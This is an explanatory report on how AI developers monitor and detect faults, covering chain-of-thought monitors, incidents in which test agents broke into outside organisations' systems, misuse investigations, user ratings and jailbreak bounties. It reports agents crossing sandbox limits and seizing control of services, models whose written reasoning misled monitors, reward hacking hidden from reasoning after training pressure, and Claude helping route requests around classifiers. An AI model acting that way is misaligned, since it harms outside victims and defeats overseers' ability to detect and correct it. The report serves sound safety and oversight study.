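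A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can read carefully. By comparison, the lightweight detector in the earlier worked example flagged about 100,000 harmless conversations a day. The 1,000 alerts don't show how common the flagged behavior is, because they include staged cases and leave out anything the monitor rated too low to flag.

The absence of top-level alerts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how well the monitor catches scheming. OpenAI has no confirmed real case to test it on. By the rule of three, no cases in 20 million sessions would put the rate below about one in seven million, but only if the monitor catches every case.

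OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some they had not. One critic called this a low bar, since employees report only what they happen to notice, and asked how the monitor would do against a model that was trying to evade it. The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system replied that a model would have to plan its evasion, and that OpenAI could currently expect its monitors to find the plan in the model's written reasoning. The researcher added that testing the monitor against models trained to disguise their reasoning was a high priority.

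The monitor mostly found overeager agents working around restrictions to finish their assigned tasks, especially when the user's request unintentionally encouraged it. OpenAI found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

#### A monitor from the same family

Another objection is that OpenAI uses its latest model to watch agents built on the same model or close relatives. If the model started to scheme, it might not report its own copies. The researcher agreed that this was a concern and that OpenAI needed to measure it, but argued that the most capable models are still the best choice of main monitor for now, because the main fault OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. OpenAI also reviews each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

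This addresses the worry about collusion well, because a monitor focused entirely on its task of reporting faults has no obvious reason to cover for another model. It is less reassuring about shared blind spots. Two models with similar training may accept the same excuse, and so may older models from the same company. A monitor from another developer would be more independent, but OpenAI would have to show a competitor its internal code.

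SecurityBrief New Zealand also notes that the review happens after the agent has acted. A faster version might eventually check actions before they take effect.

### OpenAI's alerts of June and July 2026

Between January and July 2026, models broke into the systems of outside organisations during internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. The developers were measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, and had left out safeguards that their public products have. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often released models misbehave, but they are much more useful for studying detection because they show what the monitors picked up and how staff responded.

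The OpenAI incident involved an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the main victim was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report describes several early signals. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the shared service in unintended ways. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

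The agents kept using the service until it went down late on 4 July. The next day's alert led responders to discover that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand the significance of the messages between agents.

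The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, two weeks after the alert that staff had decided was no reason to stop. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 19 July another alert flagged activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders stopped the tests, found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved, and on 20 July realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

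That last alert came from activity that played no part in the break-in, so OpenAI discovered its models' role partly by luck, after the victim had announced the intrusion.

The June alert shows that detection depends on people as well as monitors. The tool worked and responders correctly identified the cause, but they apparently treated the behaviour as an oddity of the test and had no rule requiring them to stop it. OpenAI now pages staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and has introduced a rule that teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

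These alerts came from tools that watch networks, accounts and services. OpenAI had also been reviewing chains of thought, but mainly in internal coding, so its figure of more than 99.9% didn't include research tests like these. It has since extended the review to training and testing of its most advanced models. OpenAI claims that the current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the system should do well on this case. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had stopped the test.

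### Searching old transcripts

Anthropic found three incidents in its cybersecurity tests only because OpenAI had disclosed its own. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing its tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public announcement. It searched 141,006 test runs and by the next day had found the three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left the connection open.

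The victims had not raised the alarm either. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an AI agent for its first search of the transcripts. The agent missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that batch in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had held the transcript for about seven months without anyone noticing the incident.

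Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is a cascade like the ones that screen live traffic. The four incidents involved seven runs, about one in 69 million of the transcripts searched, so a random sample of 100,000 would almost certainly have missed them all. A targeted search was feasible because connecting to the internet leaves recognisable traces. A fault such as subtly dishonest reporting leaves no such traces, so there would have been nothing simple for the first scan to detect.

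The wider search found all four known incidents again, but this is only weak evidence of high recall. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result doesn't rule out recall far below 100%. Anthropic also knew about all four when it designed the search, which probably made them easier to find than incidents it didn't know about.

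Developers can use old transcripts to measure how often a behaviour occurs, as well as to detect it. After its incident, OpenAI reviewed millions of past training and test sessions and examined how often agents had communicated without authorisation during one of the training runs behind the research model. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent was not meant to share, rose sharply as training went on. A developer who tracked only the total would have missed this increase, which is a strong reason to grade cases by severity before counting them.

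Searches like this depend on the developer keeping transcripts and someone having a reason to look. Anthropic searched because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Would the safeguards in public products have caught it?

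OpenAI argues that they would. The company uses classifiers to screen customers' requests for dangerous cybersecurity tasks, and it reports that they would have flagged high-risk outputs from the ExploitGym test as unsafe. Its coding product, Codex, also has standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, adding Codex's instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex offers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission. OpenAI found that the mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session it tested.

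The argument from classifiers is the weakest part, because classifiers would have flagged the test itself. In Anthropic's equivalent experiment, every cybersecurity classifier it tried triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored the models' actions without the instructions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They were detecting hacking in general, including hacking that the developer had asked for.

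Such classifiers are designed to catch misuse, but these incidents came from a fault in the model. The same fault could appear in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic built simulated software and data engineering tasks that an agent couldn't complete without testing the limits of its sandbox. Claude Mythos 5, which behaved worst in the real incidents, tried to cross those limits in about 60% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did. The tasks were designed to elicit this behavior, so the figures don't predict how often it happens in ordinary use. But they suggest that a developer can't rely on a cybersecurity classifier to catch this fault.

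Reviewing actions is therefore the more relevant safeguard, and Anthropic tested two versions on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One was the live check in Claude Code's auto mode, which assesses actions before the agent takes them. The other was part of Anthropic's offline monitor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 reads the session afterwards and a second stage filters the results. Anthropic built that monitor mainly to detect catastrophic sabotage.

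| Model in the incident | Live check: share of actions blocked | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have flagged the incident, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

Each monitor was weak on a different incident, so running both would have covered all three better than running either alone. Anthropic suggests that the live check did badly on the internal model because that session looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which the check was told not to block. That instruction reflects a common trade-off, since a monitor that blocked every exercise would make the tests useless.

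Anthropic has since built new live monitors for this behaviour and reports that they reliably catch the incidents that prompted them. As with OpenAI's claim, this is only modest evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident.

### When the written reasoning misleads the reviewer

The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most troubling result in the table. Throughout the session, the model's chain of thought described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitor classified the actions as permitted on that basis. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, leaving only the instructions, actions and tool results, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

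With the internal research model, by contrast, the monitor flagged nothing in the actions or tool results, and would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. A developer who always removed the reasoning would catch the first case but probably miss this one. The developer could catch both by reviewing each session twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and sending staff any session that either review flags. This would roughly double the cost of review, which seems acceptable when an agent has access to powerful tools.

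Anthropic's own staff made the same mistake as the monitor. Their report in July described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, largely because they thought Claude had believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this in the later assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had written.

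Experiments on the transcript support the change of mind. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the session in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the original session, the model clearly made that judgment for about 1% of actions. Anthropic also replayed key moments with stronger evidence that the target was real. At one of these moments, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only a direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from taking the original route.

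The model's reasoning therefore changed with the evidence, but its behaviour hardly did. Anthropic found no sign that the model was knowingly dishonest, and calls the fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence to justify what it was already doing. For a reviewer, the effect is much the same as dishonesty, because the written explanation is wrong in a way that makes the conduct look acceptable.

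This also strengthens the objection to using monitors from the same family as the model they review. Claude Opus 4.8 could miss the incident just by accepting Mythos 5's explanation, without any collusion between the two models.

Chains of thought may also be getting less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), published in December by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on the institute's tests of unreleased models. One such property is that models have little control over what they write while reasoning. OpenAI's researcher relied on this in March when defending the coding monitor, but it does not hold equally for every developer's models. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short online notes, Cheng (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored very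 high on a test of this control, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers can also damage the chain of thought themselves by training on it, for example if a monitor finds shortcuts in a model's reasoning and they penalise such reasoning until it stops. Google has measured the effect of such training. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

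According to a passage that Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a set of tasks at the start, and that the number rose in proportion to the telltale features.

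| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

At the end, the model was taking 26% more shortcuts, but a monitor that reads the reasoning could find 10% fewer. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have been misled even more, because the count fell by 61%. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

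To check that the penalty was responsible, Google examined a comparable run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. This is reasonable evidence that the penalty was the cause, but it comes from one small run, and the telltale features only indirectly measure how often the model cheated.

Training a model to repair a problem can therefore damage the signal the repair relied on. Participants at NIST's workshops raised this problem, an instance of Goodhart's law. Here it affects verification most, because a damaged signal looks like a successful repair. To confirm the repair, the developer needs a measure that was not used in training, such as traces of the shortcut in the finished work.

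OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had already warned of this in 2025. Adding a reasoning monitor to the training reward made agents more capable and better aligned when the training pressure was light. Under heavier pressure, the models kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. The early gains could lead a developer to continue too long, since the monitor's readings would keep improving.

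Google gives the accidental run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a policy can be hard to keep to. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, criticises Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* for making the same mistake more than once. Redwood points out that developers can unintentionally put pressure, in many ways, on a signal they meant to keep separate. Even selecting against the reward hacking they observe may favour models whose hacking is harder to observe.

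After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI decided to monitor reasoning more widely during training and to reward better-aligned behaviour more consistently. If the models that assign those rewards read the reasoning, OpenAI could repeat Google's accident on a much larger scale.

Exempting the reasoning from penalties may not be enough either. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes experiments that penalised models only for what they wrote in their final output, such as mentioning that they had completed a task by cheating. The models then left the penalised content out of their reasoning as well, even where it was relevant to the task. These results are early and come from toy settings, but almost every developer trains on final outputs. So if a model's chain of thought shows fewer signs of a fault after a repair, that is weak evidence that the fault has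 gone, even if nobody penalised the reasoning.

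## Misuse investigations and threat reports

When an agent breaks into the wrong system, its session usually contains most of the evidence, but a user can spread misuse over many conversations, several accounts and other companies' services. Anthropic and Google therefore have threat-intelligence teams, which work out who is misusing their products and how. OpenAI's investigators do similar work. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, calls AI companies "unlikely intelligence agencies".

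Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest recent account of this work. It covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers without permission). Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, and states that they are not typical misuse.

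### From a lead to a ban

An investigation starts with a lead from detection tools, enforcement staff, partners or public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short description of the team's methods. The detection tools include classifiers that flag single messages and clustering that groups similar requests from many accounts.

In the September report, Anthropic gives the origin of all nine influence cases. Two began with outside tips, two with "internal detections" and five with the company's own investigations. The last group is the least informative because Anthropic doesn't say what prompted those investigations.

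Investigators then look for other accounts belonging to the same people. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to produce fake political news. A Russian group developing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so an investigator who looked at just one of those eight would have found nothing about weapons.

The conversations usually show what the operation was for, and sometimes who ran it. Staff of three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location from Anthropic's systems but repeatedly named their employers and roles while talking to Claude. Anthropic can't see what happens to the output once it leaves the service, so investigators also search public sources and exchange data with other companies.

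Judging what the AI added is the least certain step. Anthropic calls this "uplift" and compares the speed, scale and depth of an operation with what the same people could have done without AI. Nobody can observe that alternative, so the result is an informed guess. In the case of a researcher planning bird flu experiments, Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical, partly because its classifiers had confined the work to its weakest models. For influence operations, it rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (a single community on one platform) to Category Six. It rated only one of eight operations above Category Three.

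Finally, Anthropic bans the accounts, adjusts its safeguards and shares indicators, such as web domains and account names, that help others recognise the same operation. Other companies also share information with Anthropic. After OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, Anthropic found an account using Claude to write batches of 50 posts in the voices of ordinary Kenyans.

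### A blocked grant application

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. Similar work could also help vaccine development, but the researchers planned to do theirs at a military institute. Staff opened an investigation even though the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request.

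Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to American models from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The platform's developers knew that Anthropic's classifiers were a problem for their customers, and had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had disguised the users' location, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform again under new identities, while its customers were still reaching Claude through partner services that keep no record of conversations.

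Claude then helped improve the evasion. It wrote much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models, after the developer presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. It also edited write-ups of the chikungunya research, and the edited versions emphasised the functions the altered virus had lost.

Developers rarely publish what happened after a repair. Anthropic did in this case, where the repair largely failed, but it doesn't say when the platform started, how many accounts it banned, how it noticed the operator's return or which safeguards it changed. A service with dozens of customers had presumably been running for some time. Anthropic says only that it keeps banning accounts as it detects them and is working on new measures.

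### A tip about a radio station

A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude every day to produce material for a local station, Radio Lengo Songo. The project had reported that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017.

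Automated detection could easily miss this, because most of the content looked like the work of a local journalist and the user had done most of the planning before writing any prompt. Other requests were more revealing. The user had Claude draft contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia, score staff articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the user relabelled the criteria in neutral terms and carried on. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the user switched to anonymous sources.

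This was the only operation that Anthropic rated Category Four, because it reached listeners on FM radio daily and local news outlets carried its content. Anthropic removed the account and built automated detections based on the operation's behaviour. The report contains no date for the tip, the first use of Claude or the ban, so it's unclear how long the nine-year-old station had been using Claude. Anthropic also gives no figure for what the new detections have caught, and doesn't say whether the station continued with another model.

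### How long the operations had run

Few cases in the report have both a start and an end date, but some include enough detail to set a rough limit on how long the activity lasted. The drone group began its project in mid-May 2026, and the report covers disruptions only up to August, so the project ran for at most three and a half months before the ban.

A French advertising company used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, several of which published nearly identical articles on 11 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network was active for at least eleven weeks before Anthropic stopped it. Anthropic describes the disruption as early because the network hadn't yet built a real audience, but it had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

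*Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's report on a Chinese state-sponsored group, gives a detection date of mid-September 2025. Anthropic published the report that November. Outsiders could calculate how long detection takes if reports gave the detection date and the date of the first known misuse for every case.

### OpenAI's and Google's reports

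OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Its local employees wrote much of its published research, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them for nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

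The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda would therefore have had little to flag. But the reports gave an insider's account of the campaign, and Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that they provided information about activity that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

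Operators' reports to their bosses are better evidence of what they were trying to do than of what they achieved, because they have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. That is one level above the radio operation, assuming OpenAI and Anthropic apply the same scale in the same way. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with the authorities, a response similar to Anthropic's.

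Google has a wider range of leads. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after a break-in. Investigators who start from the victim can find attackers who used another company's model or ran one on their own machines. The November edition covers misuse of Gemini and of tools from outside Google.

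*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that attackers seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models. The dating-app fraud in Anthropic's report used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and images, so each company could see only the part that used its own models.

### What the reports can prove

Threat reports show that developers catch some misuse, including some by capable and well-funded groups, but they don't show how much developers miss. Thirty published cases could be most of the operations if there were 35 in total, or 1% of them if there were 3,000.

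Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Even with a count this large, a higher number next year could mean that attackers had become more active or that Anthropic had become better at finding them.

Outside tips could help estimate recall. If outsiders independently identified 20 operations on Claude and Anthropic had already found eight of them, its recall on that group would be 40%. Anthropic publishes no such comparison, and the two tips in its influence cases can't replace one, because a tip about an operation it had already banned wouldn't have started a new case. Even a proper comparison would probably overstate recall, because outsiders mostly notice operations that reach the public, and Anthropic and outsiders could both miss quieter ones.

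The way Anthropic chose its cases also weakens its claims about trends. It reports that AI carried out or coordinated most of the cyber operations it describes, but a company that selects notable and novel cases will report many autonomous attacks even if most misuse is still crude. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the broader conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. That conclusion may well be true, but the selection of cases weakens the evidence for it.

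In a more systematic search described in the September report, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some were notably dual-use, meaning the same work could serve harmful or beneficial purposes. Because Anthropic mentions the harmless projects too, readers get some sense of what share could be harmful. The search couldn't include institutions that had successfully hidden their identity.

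Outsiders can verify some of the claims in Anthropic's threat reports, though a user of the social network X quoted in The National (2026) complained that the claims can't be verified and that the media repeat them uncritically. For many cyber and influence cases, Anthropic lists domains and accounts that outsiders can look up, and its findings about one surveillance company match a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. Outsiders can't check the biological cases, because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

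Anthropic doesn't identify the people involved or their laboratories because they are working scientists. It doesn't claim that they intended harm, and says that identifying them could expose them to harm. In the dating-app case, it gave some technical details directly to Apple and Google instead of publishing them. Details of how detection works could also help abusers avoid it, as could the number of Clio's clusters.

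These are good reasons to withhold names and thresholds, but they hardly apply to aggregate figures. Anthropic could publish the median time from first misuse to ban, the share of cases that began with a tip, and the share of banned operators who came back. An attacker could not learn how to avoid detection from any of these figures.

### What bans and new safeguards correct

A ban is quick, but a determined operator can often return, and some users already have what they came for.

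| Operation | What Anthropic stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Platform for virus researchers | The known accounts and the networks disguising them | The operator, who returned within days |
| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards | A consultant's use of Claude to design and build it | The finished system, which runs on local models |
| Missile and rocket development in Yemen | The developers' access to Claude | A simulation toolkit that works without Claude |
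| Distillation by operators affiliated with Alibaba | A pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts | A second pool, to which the traffic quickly moved |

OpenAI has the same problem. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that resumed using ChatGPT after earlier action against it.

Changes to safeguards are more durable because they also apply to users investigators never identified. Anthropic has launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. After studying the 832 banned accounts, it updated its classifiers for the highest-risk users and extended its activation probes to the behaviour it had found.

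There is some evidence that strong safeguards deter people. Staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cyber capabilities from Claude Fable and eventually gave up. They continued the misuse on Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic also reports finding no malicious cyber activity on Fable or its Mythos models. This is weaker evidence, at least for Mythos, because the general public can't use the Mythos models that Anthropic says distillers did not target.

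### Why the model itself seldom changes

Most of these repairs restrict who can use Claude or what gets past its filters, without changing the model's own tendencies. The September report mentions model training as a response in only one case, in which Chinese security organs used Claude to monitor dissidents. Claude refused one request but complied after further prompting, and elsewhere it complied over many sessions. Anthropic says it is using these findings to develop new safeguards and train its models, but it gives no measurements from before and after these changes.

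The dating-app case seems to show a clearer model fault. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 users, on apps presented as fully human. It is understandable that Claude played along, because the instructions resembled ordinary role-play and the fraud wasn't visible within any one conversation. But in a small number of sampled cases, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning and still stayed in character, including when users disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The same behaviour could occur on a companion app run by an honest company. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the other AI companies involved, but describes no change to the model.

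Often the model has no obvious fault to correct. Two researchers in the report used Claude to study venoms and toxins. By design, the biology classifier allowed most of this work, because such compounds can become painkillers as well as poisons. If Anthropic trained Claude to refuse such work, Claude would turn away legitimate scientists, and Anthropic still would not know who meant harm. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users. This restriction again changes who has access rather than the model itself.

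An investigation may also reveal little about the model. Basu writes that Claude refused the chikungunya research, but Anthropic attributes the block that started the investigation to its classifier. That block does not show what Claude would have written without it.

In February, Google (2026) announced that it had strengthened both its Gemini models and its security controls against misuse. It lists "in-model protections" alongside classifiers and disabled accounts. To find out whether a change to the model has worked, a developer has to compare the old and new models with the outer filters switched off.

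## User feedback, bug bounties and flaw reports

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the outside group's tests of several versions of OpenAI's model shortly before its release. With the biology classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help in getting past biosecurity screening, unlike earlier models in the same kind of test. SecureBio reported this fault on 30 October 2026, and on 6 November it received an updated version that refused every request in the test.

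Users would not have noticed the fault, because every version with full safeguards refused these requests throughout. The report, repair and retest took a week, which is very fast. But by the retest OpenAI knew what SecureBio was testing, so the perfect score is only modest evidence that the model would refuse other similar requests.

SecureBio had early access by arrangement. After release, outsiders tell a developer about problems its own systems missed, mainly through ratings and complaints, bug bounties, and unpaid research reports.

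### What a thumbs-up measures

Many chatbots let users give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings cost the developer almost nothing to collect, and because they can concern any subject, they may reveal faults that no classifier is designed to detect. But few users give ratings, and those who do are mostly pleased or annoyed about something.

This selection distorts any rate that a developer calculates from ratings. If a fault occurs in a share P of conversations, and users rate a share a of the conversations with the fault and a share b of the others, then

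share of rated conversations with the fault = (P × a) / (P × a + (1 − P) × b)

Suppose a fault occurs in 1% of conversations, and users rate 2% of the conversations without it. If they rate 4% of the faulty ones, the fault will appear in about 2% of rated conversations. If they rate only 0.5% of the faulty ones, because they hardly notice anything wrong, it will appear in about 0.25%. To find out which is the case, the developer has to grade a random sample of all conversations, and it can then use that sample instead of the ratings to estimate how often the fault occurs.

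A thumbs-up also shows only that the user was pleased, and a faulty reply can please users. *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues' study of replies that might weaken a user's autonomy, compared ratings across more than 500,000 conversations with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Users' ratings of their conversations with Claude apparently depended on whether they recognised that they had been harmed. Ratings were above average where users had adopted false beliefs with Claude's help. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, often because those users already regretted it, for instance after sending a personal message that Claude had drafted. Ratings are therefore least useful for detecting faults that mislead people, since users who don't realise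 they have been misled have no reason to complain. The evidence is limited because each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, so old ratings can help it look for drift. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most steeply around June 2025, close to the release of two new Claude models. They don't attribute the rise to the models, because the people giving ratings may have changed too.

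In a made-up example of this, users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 concern plain failures such as broken code and 40 contain flattery. If a better model halves the plain failures, users rate only 750 conversations, and the share with flattery rises from 4% to 5.3% even though flattery is no more common than before.

Ratings can do more damage when a developer trains on them, as OpenAI did with the version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Training on ratings doesn't always cause this damage. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies a reward during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The replies it chose were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as replies picked at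 random. The preference model therefore neither worsened the fault, as the raw ratings might have, nor corrected it.

A written complaint is more useful than a thumbs-down because it can identify the reply and describe what went wrong, but somebody still has to notice the problem. Even OpenAI's staff reported only some of the misbehaviour that the company's coding monitor flagged.

### Anthropic's bounties on its classifiers

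A bug bounty is a payment to outsiders for finding faults that meet published conditions. Software companies have long offered them for security holes. AI developers also offer them for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests, so an attacker doesn't have to find a new jailbreak for each one.

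Anthropic has mainly used bounties to test safety classifiers. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. To test a prototype of its constitutional classifiers, it gave participants ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, the 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak the prototype, an average of about 16 hours each.

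A public challenge followed in February 2025, run by Anthropic and the bounty company HackerOne. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants. Four teams passed all eight levels and earned a total of $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

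Later that year, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in an invitation-only round on an updated version of the classifiers. Testers have since tried to break the newest generation, which combines a probe with a text classifier. Anthropic reports that in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

Testers learn from their failures, and some are far more skilled than others, so the attempts are not a random sample. The rule of three therefore can't be used to conclude that fewer than one attempt in 66,000 would produce a universal jailbreak. An attacker who succeeds once can also reuse the method indefinitely. The result is more useful for comparing two generations of classifier, provided that similar testers attacked both. The UK AI Security Institute's quick successes against GPT-5.6's safeguards suggest that skill and access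 can matter more than hours spent.

### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to five biology questions with a single prompt, without triggering moderation. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered the same amount for ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. In 2026 OpenAI vetted the participants and required them to keep every prompt, answer and finding secret. The secrecy is sensible for biology, but it means outsiders depend on OpenAI to learn whether anyone succeeded.

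OpenAI (2026) also opened a public safety bounty in March for risks that don't count as ordinary security vulnerabilities. It excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in private campaigns like the biology one. According to Quinn, a journalist at the technology site DIGIT, its top reward at launch was $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security vulnerabilities.

In November OpenAI raised its security rewards but announced no matching rise for safety. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the new maximum applies to exceptional critical findings. The $172,000 maximum is about 23 times the safety bounty's maximum at launch, so testers who could find either kind of flaw have a strong financial reason to look for security flaws.

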